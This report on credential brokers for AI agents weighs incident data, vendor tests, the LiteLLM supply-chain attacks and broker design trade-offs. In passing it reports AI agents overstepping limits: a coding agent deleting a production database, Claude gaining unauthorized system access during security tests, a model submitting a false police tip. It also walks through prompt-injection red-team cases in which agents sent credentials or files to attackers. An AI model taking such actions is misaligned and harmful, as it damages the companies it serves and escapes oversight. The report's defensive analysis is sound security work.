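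Deletions are also easier to notice than thefts. A company knows within hours that its database is gone, but requests from a thief with a valid key look normal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that agents are involved in 1,000 thefts and 100 harmful deletions in a year. If the news reports 1% of the thefts and 30% of the deletions, readers will see 10 thefts and 30 deletions. They would conclude that deletions are three times as common as thefts, even though there were ten times as many thefts.

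Incident databases have the same problems because they collect press reports, and they can also preserve early mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. It also lists real estate among the affected industries, though PocketOS mainly serves car rental companies.

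AI developers can search their own records, which gives them a denominator, but the choice of records changes the answer enormously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic first found three in about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth, then searched a much broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The resulting rates are:

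3 ÷ 141,000 = 1 in 47,000

4 ÷ 481,000,000 = about 1 in 120 million

9 ÷ 43 = about 1 in 5

In many of the 481 million transcripts, Claude had no internet access, so it could not have broken into anything. The institute, by contrast, deliberately allowed internet access, gave the model a hacking challenge and ran it without its usual safeguards. None of the three rates applies to an agent repairing a company's servers.

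Even a developer's own count can miss incidents. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it.

Companies that run agents in production could provide useful incident data by recording the number of agent sessions, harmful actions and near misses for each type of access. For each incident, they would note how the agent or attacker got the credential, whether its scope permitted the action, which defenses were in place, how long detection took and what the damage cost. Brokers and action-level gateways already log much of this. A large company could also choose at random which teams use a broker and compare the results. This would be more reliable than comparing different companies, because those that buy brokers are probably more careful in other ways.

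Thefts would still be hard to count, but companies could estimate them with decoy credentials, which GitGuardian and others already offer. A decoy opens nothing and alerts its owner when someone tries to use it. If a company put one in each agent's sandbox, an attempt from inside the sandbox would suggest the agent was using keys it had found, and an attempt from an unknown machine would suggest theft.

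## Whether brokers keep secrets from agents in practice

A broker prevents theft only if the agent has no other way to get the secret. Most of the evidence on this comes from companies describing their own designs. Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI ran the most direct published test on September 27, 2026, using their company's product, Corvic Security Vault.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

The vault uses credential injection, so code in the sandbox receives only the name of a connector, which is a stored record of one service's address and key. Kenney and colleagues ran two black-box experiments with one connector each. The experiments covered only what code in the sandbox could observe, not the vault's internal workings. They set the expected result of each probe in advance.

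The second experiment included a positive control, because a vault that did nothing would also leave no key in the sandbox. Without supplying a credential, the code asked GitHub which user was logged in. GitHub returned an authenticated identity, so the vault must have added the key.

The negative controls checked that the key didn't go anywhere else. Some were requests to echo services, websites that return a copy of whatever they receive, and the copies contained no credential from the vault. OpenAI's service had no connector, and it rejected the code's requests because they carried no credential, even while the GitHub connector was active.

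Kenney and colleagues also searched the places where programs usually find keys. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables appeared to hold a secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Cloud servers can often get their role's credentials from an internal address. They tried two such addresses from the sandbox and couldn't reach either.

All 16 probes had the expected security result. Five tested whether the vault added the key only for the right address, and one tested whether an authorized call worked. Two probes each covered environment variables, files, unrelated websites, cloud credentials and the key's visibility to the calling code.

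The first experiment included the failed call to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, in which the vault put the key in a header instead of the web address. Nothing leaked, but the connector didn't work. Kenney and colleagues scored the failure separately from security, so the security result is still 16 out of 16.

The first experiment is weaker evidence because the one call that should have carried the key failed, so the experiment never showed that the vault was adding a key to anything. The GitHub experiment, which used only two echo services and one unrelated service, provides better evidence.

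The search could also have missed a key in an unfamiliar format, because it looked for text resembling common kinds of token. If the researchers had used a disposable key, they could have searched for its exact value without risking a real secret.

The biggest limitation is that the probes were fixed scripts, and nobody attacked an agent to try to make it find the key. Kenney and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address, when the vault renews an OAuth token, when an agent uses a browser or an MCP session, or when an attacker controls the approved service. They didn't repeat trials, test under heavy load, or verify how the vault encrypts keys or separates one customer's keys from another's. The results are good evidence that the vault passed some basic checks, but they can't show how well it would resist a determined attacker.

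### Before-and-after threat ratings

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without the vault. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
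| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

No probe tested prompt injection, so the drop in its score from 25 to 12 is a judgment without experimental support. Kenney and colleagues describe prompt injection and over-privileged connectors as the two threats that "move least", but their score for misconfiguration falls by only 3 points. Those two threats do have the highest remaining scores, as expected for threats that involve misuse of access.

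### Blocking routes around the broker

Hartman bases his advice on cloud access security brokers, older products that control how employees use online services. These work better when the network blocks direct connections than when companies trust each device to send its traffic through the broker. He therefore recommends that companies block an agent's direct connections to every service the broker handles and check those services' own logs for calls that bypassed the broker. He concedes that blocking may not be feasible on shared development machines.

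A direct connection to a service is dangerous mainly when the agent also has a stray key, because it can then bypass the broker's rules and logs.

Even a well-behaved agent may bypass a broker by accident. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that some programs ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy. In its example of a hardened setup, the agent's container has no network connection, only a channel to a proxy outside the container.

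Products differ in what they block by default. Docker's local sandboxes block outgoing web and SSH connections unless a rule allows the destination, according to its *Default security posture*. Infisical's broker by default forwards requests to unlisted sites without adding a credential, because agents often need to read documentation or install packages. This keeps the broker's secrets safe but doesn't stop an agent from sending out a key it found elsewhere. Administrators can set the broker to block requests to unlisted sites.

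An agent that can read a key and reach the internet is easy to exploit. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt asked Claude to read a file of Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the file out of Claude's reach.

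Restricting an agent's network access isn't enough to protect credentials if the agent can still access them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarizes six months of attacks on several agents by its own security testers. Network restrictions stopped the testers from sending credentials directly out of the sandbox, but the testers could often get an agent to reveal them in its chat replies. NVIDIA recommends a broker that issues short-lived tokens but doesn't report testing one.

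An agent can also leak data through an approved site. In a case reported to Anthropic, a malicious file made Anthropic's Claude Cowork product upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic to work. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. A company should therefore decide which accounts an agent may use on an approved site, as well as which sites it may contact.

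### Old keys and separation from the broker

GitGuardian's data suggest that a company moving a key into a broker could easily miss some old copies. Replacing the key at the same time is safer, because any forgotten copies then stop working.

Copying a project into the sandbox can bring keys back in. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, and lists files to remove first, such as environment files, saved Git passwords and private keys.

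The agent must also be unable to read the broker's store. Hartman requires that the agent have no network route to the store, no permission to read secrets and no access to the files that hold them. Infisical uses two identities, one that lets the agent send requests through the broker and another that lets the broker read secrets. An administrator can undo this separation by giving the agent's identity read access to a whole folder of secrets, which Infisical warns would "defeat the purpose of brokering them".

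Infisical also says that Agent Vault doesn't sandbox the agent, so customers need a separate sandbox to keep it away from other files on its machine. Any parts of the sandbox that customers build themselves deserve the most testing. At Anthropic, widely used isolation software held up, but the proxy that the company wrote to restrict Cowork's network access failed.

Brokers also need to stop one employee from using another's credentials. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* reviews the beta of Anthropic's service, released in April 2026. Anyone with API access to a workspace could start a session using any credential stored there. One employee could therefore have an agent read a colleague's documents, even though neither the employee nor the agent could see the colleague's token.

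hi120ki concludes that code in the sandbox has no way to reach credentials, but doesn't report trying to extract one. The review also describes Git tokens as embedded in the sandbox's local Git remote, which would put them within reach of that code if taken literally. Anthropic says that code in the sandbox can't reach the token, but also that the service wires the token into that remote, and it doesn't explain how both can be true. A possible explanation is the separate vault and proxy for repository tokens that Anthropic describes in *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. Searching the sandbox for a test token would settle the question.

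### Secrets in output and responses

A model can learn a secret from anything its tools return. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) sampled 17,022 skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) from a public marketplace and found 520 with credential-leak problems. Debug logging, in which a program prints details of its work to help developers find faults, accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities.

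A broker should prevent most leaks of this kind, because a program that has only a placeholder can't print the real key. But the service's response may still contain the key, as it did in Infisical's demonstration. A service that accepts its key in the URL might also repeat the full URL in an error message.

Some requests, such as one to create a new API key, normally return a secret. A broker that hides the old key will pass along the new one unless its rules prevent this. Administrators should refuse such requests when the task doesn't need them, and otherwise have the broker store the new key and remove it from the response. Kenney and colleagues also advise companies to remove login headers, cookies and keys in web addresses from their logs, which an agent investigating an outage may well read.

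### A healthcare fleet and a broker at TRM Labs

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company and proposes giving each one a credential sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent's, holds the agent's keys and adds them to its requests. The sidecar can also limit the number and size of requests and the sites they go to. It is closer to the agent than Infisical's broker, which Infisical recommends putting on a separate machine, so secrecy depends more on the isolation between containers. Maiti's design strengthens that isolation with gVisor, software that handles most of a container's system requests instead of passing them to the host's operating system.

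An audit of the nine agents' machines on March 11, 2026, shows why the company wanted this. One machine had 12 keys, including a GitHub token, in a file of startup commands. Two had configuration files that any user of the machine could read, and one of those files held all the agent's stored credentials. The company fixed the four most serious problems that day. Six of the machines had no problems above low severity.

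The audit doesn't show whether the sidecar works. Maiti describes the architecture as deployed in his abstract but later calls it the "current migration target", and a comparison table shows the latest machines still keeping credentials in files. The same-day repairs, deleting keys from startup files and tightening file permissions, didn't require a broker. He also describes a 90-day deployment, although the dates he gives run only from February 3 to March 11. The agent that performed the audit, the most powerful in the account, could log in to all nine machines and kept its own credentials in files.

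Maiti claims that the sidecar "eliminates the entire class" of problems the audit found. That would be true of keys held only in the sidecar. A developer could still paste a new key into a startup file, so the company would need to keep running the audit.

TRM Labs, which makes software for tracing cryptocurrency, wanted to use an existing broker, Infisical's Agent Vault, for its internal agents. Bhinder (2026) explains in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* that the company's secrets were in another product, HashiCorp Vault, which Agent Vault couldn't read. Bhinder added support for HashiCorp Vault, using Claude Opus 4.8 to write the code, and offered the change to Infisical.

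He tested the code instead of taking Claude's word that it worked. He wrote the acceptance tests first, then had Claude build a demonstration that fetched a secret, sent a request with it through the broker, changed the secret and checked that the broker picked up the new one. Other AI agents reviewed the code and found several mistakes. One would have stopped the broker from starting, and another would have let it start with an invalid HashiCorp Vault login and fail later without a clear warning.

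This is a sensible way to build a broker, and more careful than most published accounts. But the demonstration only tested whether the right credential reached the service, which doesn't establish secrecy because the credential could also have reached something else. Bhinder reports no attempt to extract a secret from an agent and no production results, so his claim that an attacker would get only a placeholder is a prediction based on the design, like Maiti's.

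### A test with and without a broker

No outside researcher appears to have published a leak test of a credential broker. Kenney and colleagues think the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark, such as AgentDojo, on agents that use their vault. That would help replace their rating of 12 for prompt injection with a measurement. However, most AgentDojo attacks try to make an agent misuse its tools, for example by sending a payment, and a broker would do little to stop them. To test whether a broker keeps secrets, the benchmark would need to include keys for the attacker to steal.

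*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu et al., 2026) provides a better starting point. Its benchmark runs 406 attacks on always-on personal agents such as OpenClaw, using the real agent software instead of a simplified copy. It plants fake credentials with unique markers in the agent's workspace, then searches nine kinds of output for them, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. Because the markers are unique, the search doesn't depend on guessing what a key looks like.

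One study tested five models on three platforms, none of which had a credential vault. Between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and platform. Extra platform defenses cut the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22% but barely helped Claude Opus 4.6, which was already near 22%. A broker might also help some agents much more than others, so a test of a broker should cover several models.

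Researchers could run the same attacks on three versions of each agent:

| Version | Location of the marked keys | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| No broker | In the sandbox | How often the agent leaks keys it can read |
| Broker | Only in the broker | Whether the broker keeps them secret |
| Broker with poor clean-up | In the broker, with one copy left in a file | How much secrecy depends on removing old keys |

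The test should also record how many ordinary tasks each version completes, because an agent that refuses everything leaks nothing. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented account details and tested them on tasks with phishing pages, each paired with a legitimate task. All seven models leaked information, even when asked only to sort an inbox. They leaked less in the inbox test than when a user asked them to log in, but they also completed fewer of the legitimate tasks.

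The benchmark would suit a broker well because it treats a login as safe only if the information goes to the service's official address over a properly encrypted connection. A broker can enforce that rule for passwords, however convincing the phishing page looks. But the agents in the benchmark fill in web forms, which a broker that only adds headers can't handle. The agents also hold identity and medical records that a broker wouldn't normally store, so they could still leak those.

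A convincing test would need many more attempts than Corvic's 16. Suppose that each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of exposing a key. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest leak rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of a perfect result is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
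| 25 | 11% |
| 406 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty-five attempts with no leaks would show a large improvement over the 24 leaks in 25 attempts that Anthropic saw without a broker. Showing that leaks occur in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts with no leaks. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested, so the testers should also let skilled attackers change their approach after each failure. Niu and colleagues have released their benchmark's code and Agent Vault is open source, so outside researchers could run much of this test without a vendor's permission.

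## Whether a broker concentrates risk

A credential broker holds all the agents' credentials so that the agents don't have to, which could turn many small risks into one large one. An attacker who breaks into the broker might find every key the company's agents use, rather than the perhaps five keys in a single agent's sandbox.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to show why companies need a broker, but the attack can also be used to argue against brokers. LiteLLM's gateway stores a company's key for each AI provider it uses, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When one of the company's programs sends a request to the gateway, the gateway adds the right key and forwards the request to the provider. LiteLLM is also a code library that developers build into their own programs.

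The attack began with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security flaws. Its maker, Aqua Security, had a small breach in late February and didn't replace all the exposed credentials. According to Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a criminal group called TeamPCP took advantage of this on March 19. The group put malicious code into 76 of the 77 versions of Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build system.

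LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy. The malicious code probably copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public repository from which developers install Python software. On March 24 the attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM there. Anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could get one of them. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could get one too, because other AI tools install it as a component. In one version, the malware ran every time Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

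The malware searched each machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to LiteLLM's notice, the tampered versions were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives 13:38 as the time PyPI blocked them, which would mean they were online for about three hours.

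Hartman writes that the attackers stole more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Those figures are uncertain, and neither appears in LiteLLM's notice. Unit 42 traces them to sources such as vx-underground, a malware research group, and applies them to TeamPCP's whole campaign, which hit several other products. Unit 42 also describes the 500,000 as machines in one passage and as credentials in another. In a report that Fixed Intel reproduces, BleepingComputer says it heard of about 500,000 separate data thefts, many of them duplicates, but couldn't confirm the number.

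Better evidence appeared in August, when the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 company domains, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). Another security company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organizations and over 430,000 pipelines. CloudSEK cautioned that these figures need independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). Hudson Rock's archive holds 433,909 files, so CloudSEK may have counted files as pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions an estimate of 195 terabytes, 650 times the figure Hartman gives. The best-supported number is about 2,500 exposed organizations, although the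 two companies probably studied the same files.

### How far a gateway resembles a broker

An AI gateway and a credential broker both hold many keys and add them to other programs' requests. Renjith Babu of SecureAuth, which sells a broker, calls gateways "Adjacent, not equivalent" to brokers, arguing in *The agentic identity broker pattern* that gateways protect prompts and responses while brokers protect credentials. That understates the similarity, since LiteLLM's gateway also stores credentials. The bigger difference is that a gateway's keys mostly give access to AI models, while a broker's may open code repositories and customer databases, so a breach of a broker could do more harm.

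The malware in the March attack took whatever it found on any machine that installed the package, including developers' computers and build servers. The attackers didn't break into a central store, so the attack is a poor example of either kind of breach. LiteLLM reports that the attack didn't affect its hosted service or customers who ran the official packaged version of its gateway, which pins its components to specific versions.

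Hartman claims the attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated long-lived credentials in one place. This would be true of a company that installed its gateway from PyPI that day, since the attackers would have taken every key the gateway held. But the files Hudson Rock examined came mostly from build machines, where companies had left cloud keys, Slack secrets and database passwords in environment variables. Most of the known damage therefore came from scattered secrets, which a broker would have removed from those machines.

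An attack on LiteLLM in October was closer to a broker failure. The company had an experimental platform that held a GitHub token for agents and let them propose code changes on GitHub. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that an employee accidentally published the platform's master key in May. The company removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On October 10 an attacker used it to enter the platform and copy the GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full control of every repository.

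With that token, the attacker stole more credentials from LiteLLM's build pipelines and, on October 21, published another tampered version. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of publishing this version, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

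A well-designed broker would have prevented the attacker from copying the GitHub token. But the attacker could still have sent requests through the broker with the owner's permissions, so limiting what the token could do would have mattered at least as much as hiding it.

### The average loss and the worst loss

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company has 100 agents that hold five secrets each, and attackers compromise 2% of the agents in a year. The alternative is a broker that holds 200 secrets and has a 1% chance of a breach each year. It needs only 200 because many agents use the same ones. The average number of secrets exposed per year is:

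Agents: 100 × 5 × 0.02 = 10

Broker: 200 × 0.01 = 2

The broker does better on average unless its yearly chance of a breach exceeds 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. But the averages hide how differently the losses arrive:

| | Secrets held by agents | Secrets held by a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposed per year | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of any exposure in a year | 87% | 1% |
| Usual loss when it happens | 5 to 15 | 200 |

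Over ten years, the company with the broker has nearly a 10% chance of losing all 200 secrets at once. If agent compromises are independent of each other, the company without a broker would almost never lose them all, because an attacker would have to compromise at least 40 agents in the same year.

Losing everything at once is probably worse than losing the same secrets a few at a time. If replacing a secret takes half an hour, replacing ten takes five hours and replacing 200 takes 100 hours, and the thief can keep using each one until it is replaced. A thief with every key can also delete a database and then its backups. If each secret lost in a total breach does five times the usual damage, the break-even chance falls from 5% to 1%, and the broker no longer has an advantage.

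However, the LiteLLM attack weakens the case for scattering secrets because it shows that compromises aren't independent. Agents built from the same software can all install the same tampered package. If there is a 1% chance in a year that such a package reaches every agent, the company with scattered secrets is as likely to lose all 200 secrets as the company with the broker.

A company could also use four brokers with 50 secrets each. If each has a 1% chance of a breach per year, the average annual loss is still two secrets, but a single breach exposes only 50. Splitting the secrets helps less if all four brokers run the same software and share a flaw. Renting a broker from a provider concentrates risk further, because the provider holds many customers' secrets. Hartman warns that the provider must keep those customers' vaults and policies separate.

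Nobody has published a measured breach rate for brokers, so the 1% is only an assumption, and the comparison depends heavily on it.

### Central vaults, revocation and untrusted text

Many companies already keep their secrets in a central vault, so they accepted much of this risk before they had agents. A broker that fetches secrets from that vault doesn't add a second permanent store, but it is another program that can read the vault, and agents must be able to reach it. An attacker who controls an agent can therefore reach the broker, even if they can't reach the vault directly.

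A broker also gives a company one place to cut off access. In Babu's design, each request carries a short-lived ticket, and the broker checks with the company's login system that the user is still active. When an employee leaves, their agents lose access to every service in milliseconds, without anyone contacting GitHub or Google. This only cuts off access through the broker, so a thief who has copied the real GitHub token out of it can use the token until someone revokes it at GitHub. After a full breach, the company must revoke every secret at the service that issued it.

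The broker's records could make leaked keys easier to revoke. Many of the leaked keys that GitGuardian retested still worked years later. Administrators may not know what revoking a key will break, as the title of The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) suggests. A broker that logs every request can show which agents depend on a key, so an administrator can predict the effects of revoking it. Someone still has to revoke it, and both attacks on LiteLLM began with a failure to replace credentials after a known exposure.

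The best reason to expect fewer breaches of brokers than of agents is that a broker is ordinary code that doesn't treat untrusted text as instructions, so a command hidden in a support ticket can't make it reveal a key. But an attacker who controls an agent can send the broker a request crafted to exploit a flaw in its code. Hartman rates such an attack on the broker's policy rules as a medium-to-high threat.

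### Separating the decision from the delivery

Hartman tries to limit the damage from a breach by splitting the broker in two. The Policy Decision Point decides whether to grant a request and has no access to credentials. The Credential Delivery Point can reach the vault but makes no decisions, and it issues a token only when it receives a signed approval. He sets out what an attacker would gain by taking over each part:

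| Part the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Identity service on the agent's machine | The ability to submit requests but not approve them |
| Decision point | The ability to approve requests but not read credentials |
| Delivery point | Active credentials, within limits set by the vault |

The split protects the long-lived keys if an attacker takes over the decision point. The attacker could still approve their own requests and receive working short-lived tokens. Hartman expects high-risk requests to remain safe because they need a person's approval. But the delivery point relies on the decision point's signature, so the attacker might be able to pass off a request as approved by a person.

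The split helps much less if the attacker takes over the delivery point. Stealing from the credential store doesn't give an attacker the power to approve requests, as Hartman writes in his SANS article, but an attacker who has the real keys doesn't need approval.

Hartman rates a compromise of the delivery point as critical. To issue a short-lived token, the delivery point must briefly hold the long-lived credential in memory, where an attacker inside the program can copy it. He calls this risk "irreducible" when a broker issues tokens this way. He has the program erase each credential immediately after use, which protects credentials not in use, but an attacker who stays inside can wait and copy each one the next time it is used. If 100 agents each request a token once a minute and each request takes 50 milliseconds, some credential is in memory for up to five seconds of every minute.

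"Irreducible" is too strong for services that accept a program's workload identity instead of a stored key, an arrangement Hartman himself recommends for the large cloud providers. With this arrangement, the delivery point has no long-lived key to expose, although an attacker who controls it can still use its identity to get tokens.

Hartman says the design has the same security properties on a laptop as in a large company. That seems doubtful, because an attacker with administrator rights on the laptop would control both parts.

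### Outages and emergency access

When a broker goes down, every agent that depends on it stops, so the frequency of outages matters. Hartman wants the broker to stop issuing new credentials if the decision point, delivery point, vault or audit log is unavailable. If only the approval service fails, the broker would still grant low-risk requests but refuse the rest.

This is the safe choice, but requiring four parts to work at once makes outages more common. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available 99.6% of the time (0.999^4). The broker would be down for about 35 hours a year, compared with under nine for a single part. Even a full disk on the logging server could stop every agent.

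In an emergency, Hartman allows two people acting together to bypass the decision point, for 30 minutes by default, with a mandatory review afterward. The broker still records what they do. This helps if the decision point fails, but not if the vault or delivery point does. For those failures, a company would need emergency keys like the ones Google keeps offline, and would have to protect them separately.

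Hartman also expects staff under pressure to create undocumented ways around the broker, and he treats this as a management problem that technical controls can't fully solve. LiteLLM relaxed a safeguard under milder pressure, because it wanted to publish releases more often. Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in its office, but in the week of the October attack the company let any two engineers start and approve one instead. The attacker did this with two stolen tokens. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway.

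### Using a broker's access without a secret

If a broker accepts requests from anyone who can reach it, an attacker may not need to steal any credentials, because the broker will add the real credential to the attacker's request just as it would to an agent's. A broker therefore has to verify who is calling, and its administrators have to protect its management controls.

Two AI gateways had critical flaws of this kind in 2026. In April, LiteLLM disclosed one that let an outsider with no credentials read the gateway's database and possibly change it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) warns that this could give the outsider access to the gateway and the credentials it manages. LiteLLM's *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, says the company received a report of the flaw through its bug bounty program and fixed it before publishing the details. The affected versions included 1.83.0, which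 LiteLLM had released as a safe replacement after the March attack.

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after it appeared in a public database, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026). They targeted the tables that held AI providers' credentials. OffSeq's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that nobody had confirmed any misuse of credentials taken this way.

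The other flaw, in a gateway called Bifrost, became public in September. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports that it affected gateways whose administrators had left the management login turned off. Anyone who could reach one of these gateways could run commands on it and probably use any keys it held. A newer version fixes the flaw, but before it existed, companies could have protected themselves by turning on the login and keeping the gateway on a private network.
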